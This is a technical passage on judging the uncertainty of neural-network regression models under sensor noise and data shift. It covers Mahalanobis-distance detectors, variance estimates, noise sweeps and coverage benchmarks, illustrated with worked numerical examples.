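Small input noise adds about $J\,\Gamma J^\top$ to the squared error. This amount depends on the prediction's slopes $J$, which do not appear in $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma)$. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have the same spread in training, and the prediction has a slope of 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The same noise raises the distance equally on either channel, but it adds 400 times as much squared error on the first. An alarm based on distance would therefore also respond to noise on the second channel, which may be useful for sensor maintenance but is weak evidence of error in the estimates.

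Distance also doesn't measure how well the network extrapolates. If the network has learned a straight line, its prediction 20 degrees outside the training data can be excellent if the true function continues along that line, or useless if the battery behaves differently in extreme heat. The training inputs are identical in both cases, so any score computed from inputs alone is identical too.

### Raw inputs or internal features

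An engineer can instead measure distance between the network's internal features, the outputs of one of its hidden layers. For images and long sensor windows, this is often the only practical choice because raw inputs have thousands of dimensions. Sjögren and Trygg prefer this approach because a separate detector that works on raw inputs adds complexity and is not guaranteed to detect the kind of variation that makes the network fail.

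Small input noise reaches the features through their own slopes, $J_h$. If $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the features in training, the average rise in squared distance is roughly

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_h^{-1} J_h \Gamma J_h^\top)$$

plus a contribution from any shift in the features' average. If no feature depends on a channel, noise on that channel leaves the distance unchanged, which deals with the false alarms from sensors that the network ignores completely. The link to the prediction error is still loose, because the formula weights each direction in feature space by how little it varied in training, and the prediction may hardly use that direction.

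Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, measured how loose it can be. They wrote the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of the features:

$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the displacement along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the training variance along it. Their network sorted small photographs into ten categories, and photographs of house numbers served as the unfamiliar inputs. A simple classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it reached 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%. For detecting the house numbers the order was reversed. The 503 minor directions gave an AUROC of 0.94, equal to that of the full distance, and the nine major ones gave 0.88.

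The same effect appears on a small scale with the correlated thermometers, where almost all of the rise in distance came from the difference between their readings, which varied little in training. A large feature distance is therefore good evidence that an input is unusual, but the features that determine the prediction may not have changed at all.

Sjögren and Trygg built a detector that leaves out the major directions. They fit a flat surface through the training features, keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, and score an input by its distance from that surface. They consider an input unfamiliar if it breaks the correlations found in training. In one test, they trained a network to recognise clothing from pictures that included no shoes. Most of the distance scores they compared detected shoes with an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.95 (1 is perfect),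 but the same scores reached only 0.61 to 0.73 for handwritten digits, which look far less like clothing to a person. Their detector had the best average across all the experiments, but its advantage over distance measured within the surface was not statistically significant.

The choice of layer also affects how well the distance detects unfamiliar inputs. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays of patients without medical devices, then tested whether the distance could pick out X-rays that showed a pacemaker. For one of the networks, the AUROC was 0.57 at the last hidden layer, where most researchers measure the distance, and 0.75 at the best layer. When they trained on men and tested on women, the figures were 0.56 and 0.72, and a different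 layer was best. They used the unfamiliar images to find the best layers, so an engineer without such images should not expect to reach the higher figures.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend placing separate detectors at several depths of the network and raising an alarm if any of them fires. Four detectors, with thresholds tuned on the pacemaker and sex tests, classified 71.4% of images correctly when familiar and unfamiliar images were weighted equally, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. Combining detectors this way raises the rate of false alarms. If four independent detectors each fire on 5% of ordinary inputs, at least one will fire on 18.5% of them, so each detector needs a stricter threshold.

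### Strange inputs with familiar features

A hidden layer can give an unusual input the same features as an ordinary one. If a layer passes on only the sum of two channels, the inputs (1, 1) and (101, −99) produce the same feature, and no later calculation can separate them. Similarly, if all the ReLU units that respond to temperature switch off above 40 °C, then 45 °C and 90 °C produce the same features. Ordinary training does not push the network to keep such inputs apart, because the loss favors features that help predict the training targets, and discarding other information often makes that easier.

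Distance-preserving networks restrict their layers so that this cannot happen. A common design uses residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, so that the output is $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Training limits how far each weight matrix can stretch its input, and this keeps any change in $g$ below a fraction $c < 1$ of the change in $x$. It follows that, for any two inputs,

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

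Two inputs that are far apart therefore stay apart, but this guarantee weakens with depth because the layers' factors multiply. With $c = 0.5$ and four layers, the distance between the features of two inputs may be between 1/16 and about 5 times the distance between the inputs.

The restriction also prevents a layer from discarding a channel, so noise on an irrelevant sensor stays in the features and can raise the distance, as it does with raw inputs. An engineer has to choose between features that may make an unusual input look normal and features that are sensitive to harmless changes.

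### A confidence score tied to distance

NeuralFoil (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) is a network that predicts the lift and drag of an airfoil, the cross-section of an aircraft wing. It imitates XFoil, a standard simulation program that is much slower and sometimes fails to reach a solution. NeuralFoil also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Sharpe and Hansman ran XFoil on 7.9 million randomly generated cases, of which 56% reached a solution, and trained the confidence output to predict whether XFoil would reach one.

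Left alone, this output could go wrong far from the data in the same way as a variance output. NeuralFoil uses a smooth relative of the ReLU, so its raw outputs also approach straight lines at large distances, and a line may lead to high confidence as easily as to low. Sharpe and Hansman therefore subtract the squared Mahalanobis distance from the raw confidence output $r(x)$:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-D^2(x))}}$$

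Far from the data, $r$ changes at most in proportion to the distance, while $D^2$ grows with the square of the distance, so the confidence must fall to zero in every direction. Suppose $r = 2 + t$ at a distance of $t$ from the mean. At $t = 5$, the confidence is 99.9% without the correction and about 0.000002% with it.

Sharpe and Hansman apply the correction during training as well as afterwards, so the network can learn a raw output that compensates for it near the data. The network has 25 inputs, so the average $D^2$ over a training set is about 25, and the raw output must offset a subtraction of about that size. They report that the correction has minimal effect within the training distribution. They compute the distance from the 25 encoded inputs and no hidden features, so it can distinguish an unfamiliar airfoil from a familiar one even if the network gives both the same hidden features.

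Input noise would also lower this confidence. It reduces the average value inside the exponential by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma)$, according to the trace formula, apart from any change in $r$. In the example with ten channels, the reduction is 2.5, enough to lower a confidence of 95% to 61%.

The confidence score measures NeuralFoil's accuracy only indirectly, because its training label records only whether XFoil found a solution, not the size of NeuralFoil's errors. In one example, with an airfoil absent from the training data, the score dropped where the flow separates from the wing and in a narrow region where the flow changes abruptly, which are plausible places for errors. Sharpe and Hansman do not report how well the score ranks predictions by their error.

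Their design also shows why distance alone can be too pessimistic. They express the airflow conditions so that the network's linear extrapolation agrees with physical theory, which should keep some predictions beyond the data reasonable. The distance term lowers the confidence there anyway. They gave it a weight of one and note that developers could choose another weight to allow more or less extrapolation. Caution suits their purpose because a program that searches for the best airfoil can use the confidence as a constraint and stay where the model is reliable.

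### Perturbations that bring inputs closer

NeuralFoil's guarantee covers inputs that move away from the training data, but some faults move inputs towards the centre of that data. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested this kind of change and several others in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, using EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained classifiers on two clinical collections, one with recordings labelled normal or abnormal (TUAB) and one with recordings labelled by dementia diagnosis (CAUEEG). They then altered the test recordings in five ways, at three settings each, and measured the Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's final features. The table gives the range of AUROC across the settings.

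| Change to the recording | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 0.79–0.85 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Shuffled channels | 0.58–0.78 | 0.60–0.80 |
| Wrong sampling rate | 0.55–0.65 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Low-pass filter (removes fast fluctuations) | 0.50–0.54 | 0.50–0.52 |
| High-pass filter (removes slow fluctuations) | 0.29–0.35 | 0.15–0.26 |

The distance was worse than chance at detecting recordings altered by the high-pass filter, and increasingly so as the filter removed more of the signal. At worst, an altered recording had the smaller distance in 85% of comparisons with an unaltered one. Reversing the score would have detected the filter well but ruined detection of a changed reference. An engineer doesn't know in advance which of these faults will occur, so can't choose the direction of the score to suit it.

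Noise adds variation and a filter removes it, which probably explains the result. If a fault changes the covariance of the inputs from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma'$ but not their mean, the average squared distance becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma')$, which is smaller than before if the inputs vary less. A thermometer stuck at its training average would also lower the average squared distance, from 10 to 9 in the example with ten channels.

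A fitted density can fail even more badly. Bomatter and Gouk trained a generative network on unaltered recordings and treated low density under the network as a warning sign. With the strongest low-pass filter, the AUROC was 0.02 on one collection and 0.01 on the other, so a filtered recording almost always had a higher density than an unaltered one. Among the unaltered recordings, completely flat segments had the highest density.

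A Gaussian density is highest at its mean, but few inputs fall very close to it. With ten independent channels, only about 0.02% of inputs have a squared distance from the mean below 1, while 3% have one above 20. A typicality score takes this into account by measuring how far $-\ln p(x)$ lies from its usual value in either direction. This score raised the AUROC for the strongest low-pass filter to 0.98 and 0.99, but the AUROC for the high-pass filter stayed between 0.50 and 0.59. The best score overall came from running the generative network backwards, which turns an ordinary recording into Gaussian noise, and testing whether the result looked Gaussian. Its AUROC for the high-pass filter was 0.60 to 0.90, depending on the filter's strength.

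Bomatter and Gouk also checked whether detection prevented wrong diagnoses. The classifier labelled 80.5% of the unaltered TUAB segments correctly, but only 67.5% when half of the segments had the wrong sampling rate. Withholding the segments flagged by the backwards test left almost exactly half of the segments and restored accuracy to 80.7%. Withholding the segments on which the classifier had low confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

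On unaltered recordings, by contrast, the backwards test hardly improved accuracy, while using the classifier's confidence to withhold 12% of the segments raised it to 83.8%. Using both gave 84.1% on either set of recordings. The study covers only classification, but the two measures are likely to complement each other in the same way in regression, because a score fitted to inputs alone cannot identify which familiar inputs are hard to predict.

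### Turning distance into a variance

A distance has no units of charge, so an operator cannot use it to draw an interval. Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet (2025), in *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*, convert it into a variance with a method they call epistemic nearest neighbours. They treat each of the ten nearest training examples as a separate estimate of the target, with a variance that grows with its squared distance $d_i^2$ from the new input:

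$$v_i = s_0^2 + c\,d_i^2$$

The constant $s_0^2$ represents target noise, and $c$ sets how fast neighbours lose their value with distance. The prediction is an average of the neighbours' targets with weights $1/v_i$, and its epistemic variance is

$$\sigma_e^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/v_i}$$

Both constants come from predicting a sample of the training points from their neighbours and choosing the values that give the best likelihood.

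Suppose $s_0^2$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.25 per squared degree. The epistemic variance is 0.41 when the ten neighbours are half a degree away and 10.4 when they are 20 degrees away. It keeps growing without limit as the input moves away from the training data in any direction, whereas under the rule by Detlefsen and colleagues it levels off at a preset value.

Bafna and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that the neighbours' errors are independent. Far outside the data, this assumption makes the epistemic variance too small. If the true charge changes by half a point per degree, all ten neighbours 20 degrees away are wrong by about 10 points in the same direction. Averaging does not reduce an error that all ten share, so the squared error is about 100, roughly ten times the epistemic variance.

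The constant $c$ acts like a squared slope that is the same for every channel and every input. Noise on an irrelevant sensor therefore increases the variance as much as noise on an important one, and Bafna and colleagues leave weighting the channels to future work. They also note that distances distinguish examples less well as the number of channels grows. They designed the method to speed up searches for good designs, where it matched the results of a Gaussian-process method in a tenth to a hundredth of the time, or less. This is good evidence that the method is useful in a search, which mainly requires finding unexplored regions, but weaker evidence that its intervals have the right width.

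*Delta Variances* start from the trained network instead. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, take the gradient $g(x)$ of the prediction with respect to the network's weights, which measures how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. With $N$ training examples, the epistemic variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\, g(x)^\top F^{-1} g(x)$$

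where $F$ is the average, over the training examples, of the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by its own transpose. The formula has the same form as the weight term in Wright's error bar.

It is also a squared Mahalanobis distance, apart from the factor $1/N$. At the end of training, the gradients of the training examples have mean zero and covariance $F$. The formula therefore measures how unusual a training step on the new input would be compared with steps on the training examples. This can detect some unusual inputs that look normal in the hidden features. For example, a hidden unit that adds its two inputs gives the same value for (1, 1) and (101, −99), but the gradients for the first layer's weights are proportional to the inputs and differ enormously. However, if an unusual input switches a ReLU unit off, the gradients for that unit's weights are zero and contribute nothing.

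A full matrix $F$ has a row for every weight, which makes it too large for most networks. Schmitt and colleagues kept only its diagonal in their experiments, which many training programs already estimate. Computing the variance this way takes about as much computation as one gradient, but it discards the correlations that make a Mahalanobis distance so sensitive.

The researchers tested Delta Variances on reduced versions of GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further. They retrained it and a second network on data from 1979 to 2013, then estimated the uncertainty of 252 forecast quantities, such as rainfall and wind power in particular cities, for 2018 to 2021. They judged each variance by how well it matched the actual errors, using likelihood, correlation and the fall in average error after removing the most uncertain forecasts.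 Ensembles of ten networks did best on average, and Delta Variances came close with a fraction of the computation. Using held-out data to rescale each layer's contribution improved Delta Variances further.

An accurate epistemic variance can still be almost useless as a warning of sensor noise. For a straight-line model with an intercept, the formula with the full matrix reduces to

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{N}\,\big(1 + D^2(x)\big)$$

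where $D^2$ is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance of the input and $\sigma_y^2$ is the target noise. Take the ten channels from before, with 1,000 training examples, a target-noise variance of 4 and a slope of 0.5 for every channel. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the average epistemic variance from 0.044 to 0.054, while the squared error rises by 0.625. The formula is correct about the weights, which 1,000 examples have determined well. The extra error comes from the readings.

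## Noise sweeps: does the signal rise with the error?

Before deploying a network, an engineer can use a noise sweep to test how its warning signals respond to sensor noise. The engineer adds increasing amounts of noise to held-out inputs with known targets and records the error and the signals at each noise level. The network stays fixed throughout, as it would in operation.

### Running a sweep

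The noise levels should be multiples of each sensor's real error. For example, the battery's temperature readings might have a standard deviation of 8 °C in training and a thermometer error of 0.2 °C, while the voltage readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 V and an error of 0.003 V. Noise of 0.1 training standard deviations on both channels is then four times the thermometer's normal error but ten times the voltmeter's, so the sweep would make the voltage channel look more fragile than it is. Manufacturers' specifications are a reasonable starting point, and *DnNP* used them for its air-quality sensors. But "±0.2 °C" on a data sheet may be a limit rather than a standard deviation, and it may include a constant offset as well as random error.

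The order in which noise is added and inputs are rescaled also matters, because networks usually receive rescaled inputs. *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model with Universal Differential Equations for Robust Battery Voltage Prediction* (2026) perturbs one input, a battery state that runs from 0 to 1, with noise of 1, 2 and 5 percentage points. The researchers add the noise in physical units, clip the result to the valid range, and only then rescale it with the training statistics. They repeat each noise level five times.

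Repeated draws average out the sensor noise but not the noise in the targets, because each target keeps the same value in every draw. A sweep therefore needs many different inputs as well as many draws. The standard error of a measured coverage near 90% is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 independent predictions and about 4 points with 50, which is enough to hide a real drop in coverage at low noise.

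The targets must stay unchanged, since the battery's charge doesn't change when its thermometer fails. At each noise level, the engineer records the average squared error, predicted variance and distance from the training data, as well as the coverage.

Suppose the true function is $f(x) = 5x$, the target noise has a variance of 0.25, and the training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A network has learned the line exactly and always predicts a variance of 0.25, so its 90% intervals extend 0.82 on either side of the prediction. Sensor noise with standard deviation $s$ adds $25s^2$ to the expected squared error. A second network makes the same predictions but also receives a window of earlier readings, so it can detect this noise, and its predicted variance is $0.25 + 5s^2$.

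| Noise $s$ | Squared error | Squared distance | Variance, single reading | Coverage, single reading | Variance, window | Coverage, window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 90% | 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 76% | 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 54% | 0.45 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 1.50 | 57% |

The single-reading network's predicted variance does not rise with the noise, and the input distance rises by only a quarter, while the squared error grows 26-fold. The window network's predicted variance rises sixfold, which is easy to see on a plot but too little to keep its intervals accurate. At the highest noise, they miss 43% of the targets instead of 10%. The ratio of squared error to predicted variance should stay at 1, but it climbs to 26 for the single-reading network and to 4.3 for the window network.

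A variance that rises too slowly can still be used to trigger an alarm. If the operator can accept a squared error of at most 1.25, the table gives a variance threshold of 0.45 for the window network. This conversion from error to variance holds only for the kind of noise used in the sweep.

### Robustness curves

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how error changes as input noise increases, but they don't measure an uncertainty signal. They add Gaussian noise to each feature, scaled from 0 to 1 times the feature's standard deviation in steps of 0.01. At each level they draw the noise many times, compute the mean squared error for each draw, and take the 95th percentile. They divide this value by the error on clean inputs to get the robustness curve, which starts near 1. For datasets with several numeric features,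 they also perturb each value with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, which resembles an intermittent fault.

Levene and Harris describe their two regression experiments as proofs of concept. Each dataset has 31 points, and they tested each network on its training data. One network predicts the US cancer death rate from the calendar year. Its bound reaches twice the clean error at a noise level of 0.055, or about half a year. The other predicts flu vaccination rates from a position in an ordered list, and its bound doubles at 0.073. Calendar years aren't subject to random measurement error, so these results demonstrate the method but provide little evidence about sensors.

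A bound is more cautious than an average, but it depends on the size of the test set. If sensor noise causes most of the error and the errors are Gaussian, the 95% bound is 45% above the average for 31 points and 7% above it for 1,000. Dividing by the clean error also makes a model look more fragile when its clean error is low. In the $5x$ example, the squared error doubles at a noise level of 0.1. If the target noise had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25, it would double at 0.02, even though the error would be smaller at every noise level. Testing on training data also exaggerates fragility, because it lowers the clean error.

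Levene and Harris fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

$$y(\sigma) = d + (a-d)\,e^{-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $d$ and $a$ are the lower and upper plateaus, $b$ sets the steepness, and $c$ is the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The fits are very close, but $c$ is 0.97 for the cancer network, so its error does most of its levelling off beyond the tested range.

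The ranking of datasets discards $a$ and $d$ and compares only the shapes of the curves. The cancer network ranks as the most robust of five, although its error doubled at the lowest noise level, while a heart-disease classifier whose error never doubled ranks fourth. This ranking is not useful to an engineer, who needs the noise level at which the error becomes unacceptable and can read it from the original curve.

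### A sweep with a control

Bramlage and Curio ran a noise sweep on IO-CUE (input-output-conditioned uncertainty estimation), their method for adding an uncertainty estimate to an already trained network $f$ without changing it. A second network, the estimator, takes the input $x$ and the prediction $f(x)$ and outputs a variance. It trains on the negative log-likelihood with the prediction held fixed. Bramlage and Curio include the prediction because a network's outputs for familiar scenes resemble one another in recognisable ways, and an output that doesn't fit the pattern suggests that the prediction may be wrong.

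The first network estimated depth in indoor photographs from the NYU Depth v2 collection. Bramlage and Curio trained the estimator on about 3,000 of the 27,000 training images. For the sweep, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1, and clipped the results to that range. The estimator's average uncertainty rose with the noise.

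This rise in uncertainty could have come from the image or from the worsening depth prediction. As a control, Bramlage and Curio gave the estimator the noisy image with the depth prediction from the clean image. The uncertainty rose almost as much, so the estimator was responding mainly to the image. They conclude that the estimator correctly estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the input.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The control used the clean prediction, so the error had not changed, and a variance that measured this error would have stayed flat. The estimator detects noise in the image, whether or not the noise has damaged the prediction. In normal use, noise usually does damage the prediction, but the estimator could also flag noise that does not. Bramlage and Curio also report no coverage for the sweep, so the uncertainty may have risen too little, as it did in the window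 network.

Another of their tests isolates the contribution of the prediction. They trained four depth networks, each with one kind of altered image: flipped, recoloured, blurred or grey. This time the estimator received the clean image with the prediction from the altered one. For every depth network, the estimator's AUROC was lowest on the alteration used to train that network, where the network's errors should be smaller. The estimator had therefore learned to recognise poor depth maps, even from networks not used in its training. A single predicted charge would give it no such clue, because 66% is as plausible a value as 62%.

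IO-CUE's uncertainty tracked error best on ordinary test images, with a rank correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.35 for BayesCap, an older method that uses only the prediction. The ensemble was much better at detecting unfamiliar, mirror-flipped images, with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for IO-CUE and 0.70 for BayesCap.

Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, narrowed this gap. The estimator became markedly better at detecting flipped images when Bramlage and Curio blurred and recoloured some of its training images, although neither alteration resembles a flip. It also became better at detecting street scenes from another collection, ApolloScape. In a separate test with shorter training, adding flipped images raised the AUROC for street scenes from 0.6 to 0.99 for the full-sized estimator and from 0.5 to 0.9 for the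 smallest.

The altered images probably help because they give the estimator examples of the depth network doing badly, which are rare in clean training images. For a virtual sensor that reads a window, an engineer could similarly add noise to the estimator's training readings while keeping the clean targets.

### Coverage without ranking

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, used the same collection of photographs but gave each test image its own noise amplitude, drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. They multiplied each method's uncertainty by one constant, chosen on held-out data to bring coverage close to that of a Gaussian.

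| Method | Within 1 standard deviation (ideal 68%) | Within 2 (ideal 95%) | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 69% | 93% | 0.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70% | 90% | 0.26 |
| Ensemble | 70% | 93% | 0.47 |
| Hyperspherical confidence mapping | 74% | 88% | 0.54 |

Evidential regression and the ensemble have nearly identical coverage, but evidential regression hardly ranks the errors. A single constant can correct the average width of the intervals without helping an operator identify which predictions to distrust.

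Choi and colleagues' method had the best ranking, the worst coverage at two standard deviations, and a typical error about 20% larger than the ensemble's. It predicts a target as a magnitude times a direction that should have length 1. If the magnitude is 10 and the direction has length 0.9, the prediction has length 9, and the method uses the difference of 1 as the uncertainty. When the target is a single number, the method duplicates it to form a vector.

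If the magnitude is accurate, the actual error is at least as large as this gap. A faulty sensor can make the magnitude wrong. For example, if a network that predicts $5x$ receives 2.5 instead of 2, it can return the correct magnitude for 12.5 and a direction of length exactly 1. The gap is then zero, but the prediction is off by 2.5 because the true value is 10.

Pooling predictions from different noise levels also makes a ranking look better than it is. In the $5x$ example, the window network gives every prediction at the same noise level the same variance, so its AUROC within a level is 0.5. But if an engineer pools equal numbers of predictions from the four levels and counts errors above 2 as bad, the AUROC is 0.88, only because the variance identifies the noisy periods. That may be all an operator needs, but the engineer should calculate the AUROC within each level as well as for the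 pool.

### Rising, flat and unequal responses

*DeepUQ* (2024), by contrast, trained new networks for every noise level. It used straight lines and synthetic galaxy images, and each image's target was the sum of its pixels, so the researchers could calculate the correct uncertainty. A line's slope multiplies the input noise, and summing 1,024 independently noisy pixels multiplies it by 32. The predicted aleatoric uncertainty rose with the noise in every setting, but it matched the correct value in only 7 of 12 ensemble experiments and 2 of 12 evidential ones. The mismatch was worst for images at the highest noise level.

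The standard for a match was also lenient towards methods with erratic predictions, because the correct value only had to lie within one standard deviation of the average prediction. The networks were trained on the same kind of noise used in the test, so the study does not cover a sensor that deteriorates after training.

Coverage can improve as noise rises even while the predictions get worse, so coverage alone can be misleading. *Uncertainty-aware Multi-fidelity Closure via Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) describes a model that uses a low-fidelity simulation to predict the result of a high-fidelity one. When the researchers added 5% to 20% noise to the low-fidelity output, the predictions drifted further from the correct solution, but the uncertainty bands, which had been too narrow, widened enough to cover more of it. The bands were still too narrow at 5% noise and were too wide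 at 20%.

A flat signal is correct, however, when the error is also flat. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) perturbed the inputs to a model that predicts a bearing's remaining life from vibration data, using three perturbation strengths. Each perturbation moved the input in the direction that most increases the loss, rather than at random. The predictions stayed stable and the uncertainty bands hardly widened, which the paper counts as robustness. Because the targets were unchanged, stable predictions mean stable errors, so nearly constant bands were correct here, though they would be a fault in the $5x$ example.

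Signals in the same sweep can also respond by very different amounts. In *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024), input noise changed the distributions of aleatoric uncertainty and ensemble uncertainty about ten times as much as those of epistemic uncertainty and Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty. This compares the shapes of the distributions, so it shows how sensitive each signal is to noise but not how well it agrees with the error.

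### How a sweep misleads

Overall coverage can hide failures even when every reading has the same amount of noise. Suppose the function is flat for half of the inputs and has a slope of 5 for the rest, with a target-noise variance of 0.25 as before. Sensor noise of 0.2 leaves the squared error at 0.25 in the flat half and raises it to 1.25 in the steep half. A network that predicts a variance of 0.75, the average of the two, for every input covers about 90% of the targets overall, but 99.6% in the flat half and 80% in the steep half. An engineer can catch this by calculating coverage separately for groups of inputs, for example by slope or temperature range.

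In one sweep in *DnNP*, the average error barely changed even though the model came to fail almost completely. The model completes pictures of handwritten digits from 100 known pixels whose positions are noisy. As the average displacement of these pixels grew from 0.02 to 7.4 pixels, the typical error went only from 0.148 to 0.143, and the log-likelihood was just as steady. But the share of completed pictures that showed the correct digit fell from 66% to 12%, where guessing gives 10%. *DnNP* explains that brightness dominates the error, which is averaged over all 784 pixels, whereas recognising a digit depends on its shape. A separate model was trained for each noise level, so even models that had trained on the noise failed in this way.

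The type of fault matters as much as its size. The next table shows the single-reading network's coverage under three faults that each raise the squared error in the $5x$ example to 6.5.

| Sensor fault | Squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 6.5 | 25% |
| Constant offset of 0.5 | 6.5 | under 0.1% |
| Error of 5 in 1% of readings | 6.5 | 89% |

The offset makes nearly every interval miss the true value, but it is the hardest of the three faults to detect. A constant offset doesn't change the differences between successive readings, and a slow drift barely changes them, so a window of readings reveals these faults less clearly than it reveals jitter. A sweep with only Gaussian noise therefore tests the window network on the kind of fault it handles best. The ten kinds of corruption in the benchmark by Brandt and colleagues are a better model for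 a full test.

When spikes are rare, coverage hardly drops even though a few predictions are badly wrong. *MARS* (2026), a model of battery ageing, limits the effect of such spikes. It predicts the battery's voltage from a simple circuit model, and the further the measurement is from that prediction, the more measurement noise it assumes. With one permitted setting, a gap of three times the filter's tolerance raises the assumed noise variance about 80-fold, so the spike has little influence on the estimate of the battery's state. The uncertainty in that estimate also affects the width of the prediction intervals. This mechanism could miss a slow drift, because the model can absorb small, consistent gaps into its estimate of the battery's state.

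Clipping noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 weakens the noise and reduces the picture's contrast. At a nominal standard deviation of 0.5, the strongest level Bramlage and Curio used, clipping reduces the standard deviation of the noise on a mid-grey pixel to about 0.36. A black pixel then averages about 0.2 and a white one about 0.8, so the picture loses some 40% of its contrast. The uncertainty may be rising because of either the noise or the lost contrast.

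The same happens to the battery input that runs from 0 to 1. At a true value of 1, noise of 5 percentage points leaves half of the readings at exactly 1 and lowers the average to 0.98, so the readings are biased as well as noisy. Clipping is appropriate if the real sensor has the same limits, but the engineer should then plot the results against the error that remains after clipping.

Passing a sweep is evidence only about the noise tested. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), which proposes noise tests for language models that act as judges, states this as a condition of acceptance. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise with two covariance structures to test whether the direction of the noise matters as well as its size. An engineer working with sensors could similarly compare independent noise on two thermometers with an error they share.

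Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that results for one type of input change carried over poorly to others, though they studied image classifiers, not regression networks. The size of a change predicted its effect poorly. Compressing small photographs changed the pixel values about half as much as brightening did, but it altered 22% of the classifiers' decisions, compared with 3% for brightening.

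They also trained a score to detect wrong decisions from the classifier's confidence and the stability of its decision under small changes to the image. On noisy images, the stability measures raised the AUROC by 0.13 when they trained the score on labelled examples of the same noise. The gain was 0.07 when they trained it on other corruptions, including different kinds of noise, and 0.002 when they trained it on no corruptions. An engineer who sets an alarm's threshold with Gaussian noise should therefore run a separate sweep for drift before relying on the alarm to catch it.

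## Reliability under real changes in the data

A noise sweep tests only the faults that an engineer thinks to simulate. Inputs also change when a network is used in a new hospital, in another country or over a wider operating range, and many features can then change together even though every sensor works. Researchers test this by training a network on data from one setting and measuring its coverage on data from another.

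### A benchmark of shifted images

Gustafsson and colleagues built the reference experiment of this kind for regression. Their benchmark has eight datasets of small images, with one number to predict for each image, and the test images differ from the training images in a known way. Six of the datasets are real, and four of those are medical. The other two are synthetic, and the number to predict is a count of cells in one and the angle of a chair in the other. Four more variants of the synthetic datasets, two of them with no shift between training and test images, bring the total to twelve. Each dataset has between 6,592 and 20,614 training images.

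The study compared ten methods, five common ones and five that withhold some predictions. Three of the common methods are a single network that outputs a variance, an ensemble of five such networks, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks whose variance comes only from the spread of their predictions. The fourth, quantile regression, trains a network to output the two ends of a prediction interval directly. The fifth, conformal prediction, puts an interval of the same width around every prediction, based on the errors on held-out images.

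Before the test, the researchers moved the ends of each method's intervals by a constant so that exactly 90% of the targets in held-out images without the shift fell inside. A badly scaled variance output therefore cannot explain a large loss of coverage on the test images. The table gives the test coverage for three of the methods.

| Target | Change from training to test | Single network | Ensemble with variance outputs | Conformal |
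|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | None | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Cell count, tails | Trained on 51–150 cells, tested on 1–200 | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| Cell count, gap | Middle half of the range missing from training | 66% | 71% | 64% |
| Chair angle | None | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Chair angle, tails | Trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Chair angle, gap | 30–60° missing from training | 69% | 73% | 66% |
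| Wealth from satellite images | Other African countries | 84% | 87% | 87% |
| Heart volume | Trained on contracted hearts, tested on full ones | 73% | 80% | 60% |
| Brain tumour area | Other scans, divided at random | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| Skin lesion area | Austria to Australia | 80% | 82% | 71% |
| Cell nuclei area | Other hospitals | 59% | 55% | 84% |
| Building area | American cities to rural Austria | 70% | 81% | 64% |

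None of the five common methods reached 90% coverage on any real dataset. The closest result, 89%, was for brain tumours, where randomly dividing the scans left little shift. When Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts in steps, coverage fell with each step.

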